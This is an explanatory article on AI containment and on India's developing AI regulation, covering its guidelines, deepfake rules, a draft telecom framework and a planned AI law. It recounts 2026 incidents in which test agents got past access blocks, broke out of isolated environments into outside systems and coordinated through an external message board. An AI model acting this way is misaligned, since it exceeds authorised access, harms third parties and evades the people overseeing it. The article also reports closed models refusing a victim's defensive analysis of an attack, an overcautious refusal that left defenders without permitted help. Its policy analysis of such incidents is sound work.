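# AI safety regulation in India and other countries, and the limits of containment

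## What does it mean to contain AI, and why do governments want to?

Containing artificial intelligence (AI) means keeping dangerous AI capabilities under the control of accountable people and out of the hands of others, through law, technical measures or agreements between states. This mainly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for the country's government bodies, describes frontier AI as "an anticipated step change in capability". Governments are writing rules for these models while trying to master them before their rivals do. India relied on existing statutes for years and is now preparing its first AI law.

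### Chips, training, weights and use

Developing a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia and made in Taiwan. Chips are physical objects with buyers and shipping addresses, so a state can count them or stop them at the border. States usually do this through export controls, which require government permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

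The developer trains the model on those chips. A program feeds it a huge amount of text, has it predict each next fragment, and after every error adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly towards a better prediction. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Engineers measure the amount of calculation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each internal number and each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion numbers and 10 trillion fragments of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can work this out before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, which makes it convenient for lawmakers. Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer in this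 example would have no extra duties, however dangerous the model turned out to be. Training is the second point at which a state can act. It can require developers to notify it of large training runs, or to have their models tested by an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models and develops testing methods.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer may guard the file or publish it, and a model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that publishing the weights does not reveal how the developer made the model, but lets other people load it on their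 own machines. A state can forbid or delay publication and require protection against theft, but it cannot recall the file once copies are on computers in many countries.

Most users reach a closed model through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore record requests, block some of them and close accounts, and a state can order it to do so. This makes use a fourth point of control, but control here is also incomplete, because a customer can train another model on the first one's answers and so give it some of the same abilities, a process known as distillation. Customers also depend on a service that a foreign government may order closed. This is why India and others are interested in sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing capacity that a country itself controls and that no foreign government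 can switch off.

### The harms that governments cite

Most official statements list cyberattack as the first risk. The Australian framework warns of a "vulnerability storm" in which frontier AI increases the risk from existing weaknesses, such as old software and careless security habits, and speeds up the consequences. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after they are disclosed, according to security agencies' advice reported by Cyber Daily. But defenders use AI to find flaws too, so a ban on models that can do this would also stop their work. In October 2026, the Australian authorities took several government websites offline for urgent repair because security researchers abroad had used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

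Biological weapons are the second concern. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which India signed along with 27 other countries and the European Union, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. The fear is that a capable model could give a person with bad intentions some of the expert guidance they now lack to make a working pathogen. Making one still takes laboratory skill and materials, and how much a model reduces that obstacle is disputed. If the fear is right, control over weights matters more here than for any other harm, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model after discovering what it can do.

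Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or sound that pass for a real person, are at the other end of the scale. Ashwini Vaishnaw, who heads the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the ministry that leads India's AI policy, called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). People can make deepfakes without a frontier model, so limits on chips or large training runs do little to stop them. The state has to act on how people use AI and on the platforms that carry the results.

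The remaining harm is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developers and users authorised. At the NDTV World Summit in Delhi, Vaishnaw said that control over agents and models "has to be in human hands" and asked for "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* noted that he did not explain who would have the power to stop them. He is concerned about agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

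By then, several agents had escaped their limits. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that about 700 agents took part, Exame reported. On 15 October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, announced that models under test had also reached live systems of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed,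 and they learned of it only after the AI providers examined their own records, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*.

The governments responded by focusing on the company. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, chairman of a US Senate subcommittee, argued at a hearing on 30 September for liability on the principle "if you break it, you pay for it". California sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. Its complaint says that OpenAI told the state of more than 80 occasions when it had lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has yet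 ruled on the allegations. Australia went furthest, announcing on 10 November a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. Its government also accepted 18 recommendations, which include considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted by Information Age, conceded that the direct implications of the Medicare incident had been minor, but he worried about where else the same thing could happen.

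### Regulation and containment

All these measures are regulation, which places duties on identifiable firms. That can work for OpenAI, which has offices and assets, and whose chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled to Sydney to tell a parliamentary inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also said that others might deliberately use agents in the same way. Containment, which means controlling who has the capability at all, is aimed at those others.

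Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack shows how much the two can differ. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, told an audience at the Slush conference in Helsinki that staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with closed models. The models' safety limits blocked the work because the material dealt with attack methods. After trying several, the staff turned to an open-weight model, which they could adapt and run on their own machines without an outside provider's restrictions. ETN reported his account in *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

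The providers set the limits in this case themselves. If a law had required those limits and every provider had complied, anyone with suitable hardware could still have downloaded a model that did the forbidden work, so regulation would have succeeded without achieving containment. The user here was a victim defending itself, but Wolf acknowledged that what makes open models useful to defenders can also help attackers. His account shows only that the open model was good enough for this task, not that it was as capable as the best closed models. Some dangerous tasks don't require the best model either, and CERT-In has separately described criminals using publicly available AI attack tools against Indian organisations.

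A state can also contain AI without regulating it. A government that kept a powerful model inside one guarded laboratory would have contained the model, even if no law protected the people the laboratory used it on.

India's government hopes to narrow the gap with what it calls a techno-legal approach, which combines legal duties with technical safeguards built into systems. For example, after the incidents CERT-In advised developers to confine agents with network controls rather than rely on instructions to the model alone. Such safeguards hold as long as the developer runs the system, but anyone who has the file for an open-weight model can retrain it until its built-in safeguards no longer work.

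### Suleyman's containment problem

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is the best-known statement of the wider difficulty. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI. In an extract published by Rowe (2025) in *FROM THE PAGE*, he defines containment as "the overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies". Containment in this sense goes beyond keeping a capability in accountable hands, because it includes the power to end a technology at any stage of its development or use.

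He argues first that inventors lose control of their inventions after releasing them. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted it for music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives for mines and railways. Neither man was careless, but no individual can foresee all the consequences as other people copy and adapt an invention.

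Boston's summary of *The Coming Wave* describes a cycle of demand in which people want a useful tool, somebody makes a cheaper and better version, and more people then want that. A general-purpose technology such as electricity has buyers in nearly every trade. This keeps the cycle going and makes it very hard to stop diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other companies, countries and individuals. Suleyman expects AI to spread in the same way, but faster, because it improves quickly and works with growing autonomy. In *AI and society*, he told the consultancy Roland Berger that competition between states, huge financial rewards and an open research culture all encourage its spread.

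He supports this with examples of failed containment. According to the paraphrase in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, authorities tried to contain the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and the rulers of Tokugawa Japan and Qing China resisted foreign technology in general, but none of these efforts worked in the long run. The examples are good evidence about inventions that a workshop could copy from a sample, but weaker evidence about frontier models whose weights haven't been released, because making one takes a quantity of specialised chips that no workshop can produce.

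Suleyman argues that containment must be possible because of how few people it may soon take to disrupt a society. That once required an army or an industrial base, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology could give comparable power to a small group with a laptop or a local laboratory. If he is right, a world that fails to contain the technology has to trust everyone who holds it. He does not believe laws will be enough. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer", a way to shrug the problem off, because governments are distracted and short of skills, and the technology changes before a law arrives. The book ends with ten steps meant to reinforce one another. They start with far more money for safety research and audits of safety measures, and later include export controls to buy time,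 governments that build technology themselves, and an international treaty on the nuclear model.

Critics of *The Coming Wave* dispute both its account of the threat and its proposed remedy. A review on the site of the US Air Force's Air University says the book overstates the threat from AI and synthetic biology. The incidents of 2026 weaken that objection on cyberattacks, though they did limited damage, and they provide no evidence either way about biology. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong complains that Suleyman is mostly vague about what failure would look like. This matters for policy because a government that cannot say what it is trying to prevent cannot tell which of the four points of control to focus on.

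The fullest reply to Suleyman, Mitcham and Fuchs's *AI's Wave*, accepts that the danger is real but calls many of the remedies naive. Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety. Mitcham and Fuchs respond with the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between the moon and the ghetto. Putting a man on the moon was daunting, but lifting people out of poverty is a different kind of problem, and they argue that international AI safety is more like poverty. Money and engineers would not solve it, even if both were available. They also question who the "we" is that Suleyman expects to act, a weakness he admits, since his ninth step is to build a movement that could fill the role. They credit European and American lawmakers with attempting two of his steps, greater state involvement and international rules, but doubt that either Europe or the United States could serve as a model for the world.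 They also ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect uncontained AI development and prevent it from becoming a global danger. That is partly a problem of verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Suleyman's audits can examine a company that cooperates, but a treaty would also have to deal with states that refuse inspection.

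## What rules does India have for AI?

India has no law written specifically for AI. Companies that build or use AI there are subject to laws passed for other purposes and to their own sector's regulator. The government has also issued voluntary guidelines. It tried a stricter approach once, in March 2024, but dropped it within about two weeks.

### The permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry, MeitY, sent an advisory to online platforms. It said that anyone who wanted to offer Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still being tested had to get the government's explicit permission first and label the output as possibly wrong. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers by telling a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist.

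The wording could have covered every language model, since they all make mistakes. Start-up founders and investors protested, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, said within days that he meant only large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

The ministry had little basis for a licensing system. It had issued the advisory under rules on how online intermediaries handle other people's content. Those rules contain no procedure for approving a model, and India had no public body set up to test one. Eight months earlier, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had proposed a statutory regulator, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, and legally binding duties for high-risk uses that directly affect people. MediaNama's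 *TRAI releases recommendations on AI, big data usage in telecom sector* (2023) noted that the government had no intention of creating such duties, and cited Chandrasekhar's earlier refusal to "hard code all the do's and don'ts". The permission rule therefore contradicted the minister's own policy, and dropping it returned the ministry to its previous position. Only the labelling provision lasted, and MeitY has since written a version of it into binding rules.

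### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY published its general AI policy, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote the guidelines with more than 2,500 public comments on an earlier draft to consider. The government presented the document again at its AI summit in February 2026, so some later reports date it to then. The guidelines are not binding. Where they use verbs such as "mandate" or "require", the committee is recommending that a ministry or regulator impose the requirement.

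The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, because existing laws can deal with many of the risks. It wants sector regulators to govern applications of AI, not the underlying technology. A state can act at four points (chips, training, weights and use), and this approach mainly covers use.

The committee took its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had published three months before. They are Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. Most would fit almost any country's AI policy, but Innovation over Restraint is more distinctive: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary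 restraint."

The principle applies only when other things are equal, so it gives regulators no reason to hold back if they have evidence that a system causes harm. When nobody knows yet, it favours release. That is reasonable for an app that advises farmers, because its maker can withdraw it, but much riskier for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The committee also wants India to assess risk using empirical evidence of harm, and proposes a national database of AI incidents to collect it. But the database is only a medium-term item in the committee's action plan, so regulators have to apply the principle before they have much of the evidence that could override it.

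The recommendations fall into six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. The proposals on infrastructure and capacity building are mostly meant to get more people to use AI, through shared datasets, subsidised computing, tax rebates for small firms and training for officials and police. On policy, the committee asks for a review of existing laws. For example, it wants lawyers to check whether the current wording of the law against prenatal sex selection covers AI models that could reveal the sex of a foetus from radiology images.

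The committee relies mainly on voluntary codes to reduce risk. Firms that adopt them could receive a government certificate or a place in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tests a product under supervision with some legal immunity. Companies would publish the results of their safety tests, while competitors and civil society would watch for violations. Some of these measures could become compulsory as the industry matures.

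Ravindran's committee gives the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which Indian finance already uses, as its example of the techno-legal approach. A customer gives permission through a digital consent token, and the system shares the customer's records on those terms. Applied to AI training, DEPA would let developers use personal data with privacy protections and leave an audit trail. MeitY launched a DEPA handbook on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The committee concedes that the privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that DEPA has only a limited role once the model is trained. DEPA therefore does much less for people the finished model might harm than for people whose data go into it.

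On loss of control, the committee warned that advanced AI systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that make security problems worse. Something similar happened eight months later, when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together through an external message board, as Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) recounts. The committee recommends that a person be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. Where events move too fast for a person, as in algorithmic trading, it suggests circuit breakers and automatic limits. It also recommends regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors.

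These precautions mainly apply to organisations that have deployed an AI system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested by their developer, and the Indian organisations whose systems other models entered had not deployed those models. Hugging Face and these organisations could not have protected themselves by supervising their own AI better.

Liability is less settled. The committee favours a graded system, in which each firm's responsibility depends on its function, the risk it could anticipate and the care it took. But the committee does not work out how a lender, a start-up and a foreign developer would divide the loss if the start-up built the lender's chatbot on the developer's model and a customer lost money because of the chatbot's false advice. The committee also cites the RBI committee's advice to be "tolerant" of a financial firm's first or one-off error,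 though it adds that the rule of law is paramount.

Section 79 of the Information Technology (IT) Act of 2000 leaves the same gap. It protects intermediaries from liability for other people's content, provided they do not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. Ravindran's committee thinks many AI systems that generate or alter content would not qualify, and asks for an amendment to make this clear. An official quoted in Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* in July 2026 went further, saying it was "not a fair" argument that a company bears no responsibility because it only provides the tool, though his opinion would not bind a court.

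The action plan sorts the work into short, medium and long term without setting dates. The short-term tasks include new institutions, a framework for classifying risks, a search for gaps in the law and clear rules on liability. The medium-term tasks include common standards, the incident database and amendments to existing statutes. New laws are left for the long term. A year on, Mint (2026) credited India with progress on several of the recommendations. Business Standard's *On the anvil* reported that the risk framework was still being prepared in June 2026. MeitY is nevertheless preparing an AI statute, which the committee had left for the long term.

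### What companies have to obey

India's binding rules for AI come from several laws and regulations. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be prosecuted under the IT Act and the criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita. Platforms that carry the deepfake are subject to the IT Rules of 2021, which MeitY amended in February 2026 to deal with synthetic content.

The amendment covers sound, images and video that a computer has made or altered so that they pass for a real person or event. Routine editing, such as correcting the colours in a photograph, is exempt. A service that lets people make synthetic content must label it prominently and, as far as technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier in the file. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload where needed.

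India now gives platforms very little time to remove content. After a court order or a government notice, a platform has three hours to take down unlawful material, down from 36, whether or not AI produced it. After a complaint about intimate images or impersonation, it has two hours, down from 24. A platform that fails in these duties can lose its immunity under Section 79 and become liable for what its users post. That is a serious threat to a company with millions of users in India, and it gives the company a reason to remove material before checking whether the order was justified.

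India's labelling rules regulate AI-generated content rather than the models that produce it. Someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer can leave out the label, and the rules then depend on a social network recognising the image as AI-generated when it is uploaded. NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law* reports officials saying that the planned law could examine the systems themselves.

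The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to have consent or another lawful ground before they process personal data. It allows penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). The government issued the rules in November 2025, shortly after the AI guidelines, but gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, before the main duties would apply. The Act also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves. Ravindran's committee lists the scope of this exemption for AI training among the open questions. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so how far the Act restricts them will depend largely on the answer.

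Under directions CERT-In issued in 2022, companies must also report cyber incidents to the agency within six hours of noticing or hearing of them. Ministry sources quoted in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) said that this duty already covers AI agents that act beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for reports. A shorter deadline would have made no difference to the Indian organisations whose systems AI models entered in 2026, because none of them had noticed the intrusions.

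Regulators of individual sectors have more power over the firms they supervise. In early 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which oversees the securities markets, amended its regulations to make brokers and other intermediaries solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use and for the security of investors' data, even if another company made the tool. The RBI has similarly held banks responsible for the IT services they outsource since 2023. The RBI committee's August 2025 report, which proposed the seven sutras, was only advisory.

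### TRAI's draft for telecom operators

TRAI has proposed much more detailed duties in its draft guidelines on the use of AI in telecom networks and services, published on 30 October 2026 with comments due by 27 November. According to The Tribune's *TRAI releases draft AI guidelines for telecom sector* (2026), TRAI presents them as a way to apply the national guidelines consistently in a sector that matters for national security and emergency response. The law firm Khaitan & Co sets out the terms in *Accountability By Design* (2026).

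Suppose an operator wants to buy an AI system that detects fraudulent calls and blocks the numbers behind them. Under the draft, its board must already have approved an internal AI policy, which the operator must file with TRAI within seven working days of the policy taking effect. The operator must also have an AI Governance and Safety Committee under a senior executive. The operator must list the system in an inventory of all its AI systems, including those it has switched off, and classify the system as high, medium or low risk.

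Before signing a contract, the operator investigates the vendor and gets information on what the system can and cannot do. The contract must include enforceable terms on audits, inspection, incident handling and the division of risk. Before switching the system on, the operator needs assessments of its accuracy, robustness, explainability, fairness and human oversight, and it needs new ones if it later modifies the system.

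If an update makes the system block thousands of legitimate customers, some of whom can no longer reach emergency services, the operator must record the failure, investigate it and limit the damage. It must also report the incident to TRAI within a set time if it counts as critical or high-severity. Customers need a way to complain and get a remedy. Khaitan & Co stress that the operator keeps ultimate responsibility for the outcome, even if a vendor built the system.

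This is strict by Indian standards. Ravindran's committee had advised regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements unless they considered them necessary, and TRAI evidently thinks they are necessary for telecom networks. Even so, the operator classifies its own systems, and the draft contains no separate penalties. How well the rules deter violations depends on the legal force TRAI gives the final text and on its use of other powers.

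The draft also applies to developers only through their customers. An operator can demand audit rights from a vendor that wants its business, though a small operator may have little success with one of the largest AI companies. An operator has no contract with a laboratory whose test agent breaks into its network, so a procurement rule could not have stopped the agents that entered Indian firms' systems. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that those agents belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI.

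### The advisory bodies and the safety institute

In April 2026, the government created the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate all these regulators. Ravindran's committee had proposed a group under the government's principal scientific adviser, with the RBI, SEBI, TRAI and other regulators among its members. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the actual group, which has ten members. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* lists ministers, senior advisers and the top civil servants of several departments, but no sector regulators. The government also added economic work to the group's duties. The group is to direct public money to a few uses that can produce measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to look at retraining workers whose jobs AI affects.

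A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in the law. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, heads it, and its members include Ravindran as well as the director of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry associations. Neither body can give orders to a company. An official told Hindustan Times, "They are not regulatory bodies" (*Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*).

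The expert committee has proposed a centre to watch for new AI capabilities and identify specialists who can assess them. Business Standard's *AI capability watch centre on the cards to assess emerging risks* reported in July 2026 that the government was likely to establish the centre within six to 12 months. It could warn ministers about emerging risks, but someone would still have to test the models.

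The AI Safety Institute is supposed to do that work. MeitY consulted companies, universities and civil society groups about it in October 2024. Participants told Hindustan Times (*Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*) that the institute would identify harms and set standards without becoming a regulator, so its frameworks would not be binding. Vaishnaw announced the institute in January 2025, with plans for a central hub and partner institutions across the country.

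Official and press accounts since then differ on whether India's AI Safety Institute exists. Ravindran's committee called it "recently established" in November 2025. Three months later, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, listed it among the institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing. In July 2026, officials said that both advisory bodies wanted the government to set it up faster, partly to help India get access to frontier models. In September, Business Standard described it as already established. A week later, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) treated it as something India still lacked.

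The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme. On 7 October 2026, the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that it had 13 research projects in its Safe and Trusted AI programme and would add more once the institute, which was meant to organise them, was formally constituted (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*).

The projects are useful but narrow. Ravindran's committee says the mission's work covers bias, privacy, explanations of AI decisions and machine unlearning (making a model forget something it has learned). Little of this would help determine whether a frontier model can break into a power grid. At the same event as Shrivastava, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". Without its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test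 tasks, India has to rely on tests that may not cover its languages or social conditions.

India has also budgeted little for AI safety. The original budget of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, set aside ₹20.46 crore for the Safe and Trusted AI programme. That is about 0.2 per cent of the mission's ₹10,372 crore. Computing capacity gets ₹4,563 crore, according to the Financial Express article *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Britain started its safety institute with £100 million, or roughly ₹1,100 crore, more than fifty times the Indian programme's budget. The Indian guidelines call for "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat for the country's own safety institute, but don't specify a budget or how many staff it needs.

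CERT-In already has access to a frontier model, although the institute is not yet properly running. In November 2026, a senior official said that the agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos in small, controlled experiments to find software vulnerabilities. The experiments are small because the model runs on other companies' servers, and CERT-In does not want to send sensitive government data there. They help find flaws in Indian software but do not test whether Mythos itself is safe, which a safety institute would do.

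### Self-regulation and the case for existing law

In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that the guidelines achieve little and amount largely to self-regulation by industry. The committee admits that existing laws work only if regulators enforce them predictably and on time, but Sinha thinks it offers nothing substantial to make that happen. He also finds the committee vague on liability, where it recommends graded responsibility while warning against stifling innovation. He sees specific proposals only on deepfakes, which are politically sensitive, and thinks the committee avoids the issue of facial recognition in public services.

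Krishnan has defended light-touch regulation as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The argument for it is stronger than Sinha acknowledges. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used AI, and a bank regulator knows more about lending than a new AI authority would. A general law passed in 2023 or 2024 would also have contained little about agents that break out of tests. The committee allows for binding rules later, and SEBI and MeitY have both issued some since the first draft of the guidelines appeared in January 2025.

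Another argument for restraint is that a blanket law could burden start-ups that merely build on other companies' models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, founder of the company TalentiFi-X, made this argument to Business Standard, calling India "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He would keep rules voluntary for models and make them binding where a company uses AI in hiring, credit, insurance or public services. He would change his mind about keeping the rules for models voluntary if an Indian laboratory began training at frontier scale.

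Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, draws the opposite conclusion from India's dependence on foreign models. He argues that these models may be biased in ways that only tests for Indian languages, accents, castes and religions would reveal. He wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of a frontier model, but he would leave low-risk applications under voluntary standards.

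Both men accept binding rules for high-risk uses and want India to be able to test AI systems independently. They disagree about frontier models themselves, and the incidents of 2026 support Padmanabhuni's position. Existing law works best when a victim notices the harm and can find a responsible firm within reach of an Indian court. In the 2026 incidents, the organisations that AI agents entered had not noticed the intrusions, and the developers were abroad. An Indian regulator might not have prevented the intrusions either, but no Indian body currently has clear authority even to require a test before a model is released.

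Krishnan has moved somewhat from his 2025 position. On 25 November 2026, he said the government's papers on AI regulation were "in the final stages", according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*.

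## Why is India now preparing an AI law, and what could it reach?

India's government previously considered a law covering AI in 2023, when it proposed a Digital India Act. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, describe a 2023 ministry presentation that proposed quality testing for high-risk AI systems under a legal framework, but note that MeitY had not circulated a draft.

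By the end of 2025 the government had dropped the idea of a general AI law. On 19 December, six weeks after publishing its AI guidelines, it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that a single law for all sectors was unnecessary at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government listed bias, discrimination, exclusion and limited transparency among the possible harms, and pointed to existing laws and sector regulators as the remedy.

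### The change of position

By April 2026, Indian officials were again talking about binding rules. One told Business Standard that a planned framework would apply to every company operating or offering AI tools in India. They were worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved able to break into old software systems, and one official expected every company in the field to have similar or better capabilities within two to three years. In June, Business Standard reported that the AI Governance and Economic Group was working on a risk framework and a "proposed AI law".

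Vaishnaw announced the change on 8 October. "Time has come for AI regulation," he said, and promised a consultation paper within a month on safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harms. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* points out that he spoke at the launch of a World Bank report that advises poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* quotes him as saying that "a decision has been made" on how India will regulate AI, which leaves some doubt about how much the consultation can change. He also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work.

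He went a little further at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, where, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, he said that the risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works?* (2026) stresses that he announced no draft or timetable for legislation and did not say whether he wanted a standalone law, amendments to existing ones or something else.

Vaishnaw gave no reason for the change. His top civil servant, Krishnan, came closest to giving one on 8 October, when he said that the government had not yet addressed certain threats, which he did not name, and that "the existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" than when the World Bank prepared its report.

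Mythos is more likely than the rogue agents of 2026 to have started India's work on an AI law. Officials mentioned Mythos in both April and June, and the work was under way by June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agent incidents may still have persuaded the minister, Vaishnaw, to go public, although CERT-In announced the intrusions into Indian systems a week after he promised the paper. Both explanations are inferences that the government has not confirmed.

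### Conflicting reports in November

Vaishnaw's self-imposed one-month deadline passed on 8 November without a paper. Reports that month, based on unnamed officials and other sources, differed on what the ministry was writing.

NDTV Profit reported that a draft law was in its final stages and that the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. It said the consultation paper could come out the following month, with 60 days for comments, and the government might introduce a bill in the Budget Session of parliament. NDTV, its sister outlet, described a much earlier stage. In its report, officials said the ministry was still vetting the paper internally. Other ministries would see it next, then the public, and the government would start drafting legislation only after that.

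Both reports could be partly right if the ministry has a working text that it does not yet count as a draft. We can infer little about a bill from Krishnan's remark of 25 November about papers in their final stages. The Budget Session usually begins around the end of January and runs into early April. If the ministry published the paper in mid-December and allowed 60 days for comments, they would close in mid-February. That would leave about seven weeks to read the comments, settle the text and introduce a bill, which is feasible only if most of the text already exists. If the ministry follows the sequence of steps NDTV reported, a bill in that session is very unlikely.

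The reports also differ on what the law would do. Safety requirements for the most powerful models would apply to a handful of developers, nearly all foreign. The officials who spoke to NDTV wanted to avoid a new regulatory structure. They would use existing law where possible, including the rules for online intermediaries, and add a liability framework and testing standards. Their approach depends partly on whether AI systems count as intermediaries, a question Ravindran's committee had wanted to settle with an amendment.

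A ministry official explained to Hindustan Times why much of the work is being left to sector regulators. They can be strict with banks or securities markets, the official said, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". Several regulators have already acted. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) lists the RBI's June draft guidelines on the risks of relying on models, an insurance regulator's working group on AI, and consumer rules on algorithmic rankings in online shops that take effect in January 2027.

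Kazim Rizvi, who founded the think tank The Dialogue, told NDTV that India is right to take its time because sector regulators are responding to the risks they see. He cited a recent SEBI rule that requires investment advisers to tell clients how much they use AI and leaves the advisers responsible for the decision. NS Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, disagreed. She accepts the intermediary rules as a stopgap but wants a law soon, and wants it to cover anyone who uses AI. Rizvi's example works because SEBI already supervises investment advisers. Nappinai has the better case on frontier models, because no sector regulator has similar authority over the developers of general-purpose models.

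### The draft framework for AI training

On 31 October, while the consultation paper was going through the ministry, MeitY launched a narrower but more detailed proposal, its handbook on DEPA for AI training. The handbook explains how hospitals, banks and public agencies could let developers train models on their records without handing the records over.

Suppose a start-up wants to build a model that finds tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using images from several hospitals. Lexplosion Solutions' *MeitY Introduces Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) For AI Training* (2026) sets out the steps. The hospitals remove details that identify patients, encrypt the images and tag them so they can be traced. The start-up states what it wants the data for, and an electronic contract system checks the request against the hospitals' terms. Training takes place inside a secure computing environment,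 so the start-up never sees the raw images. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to answers or outputs, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

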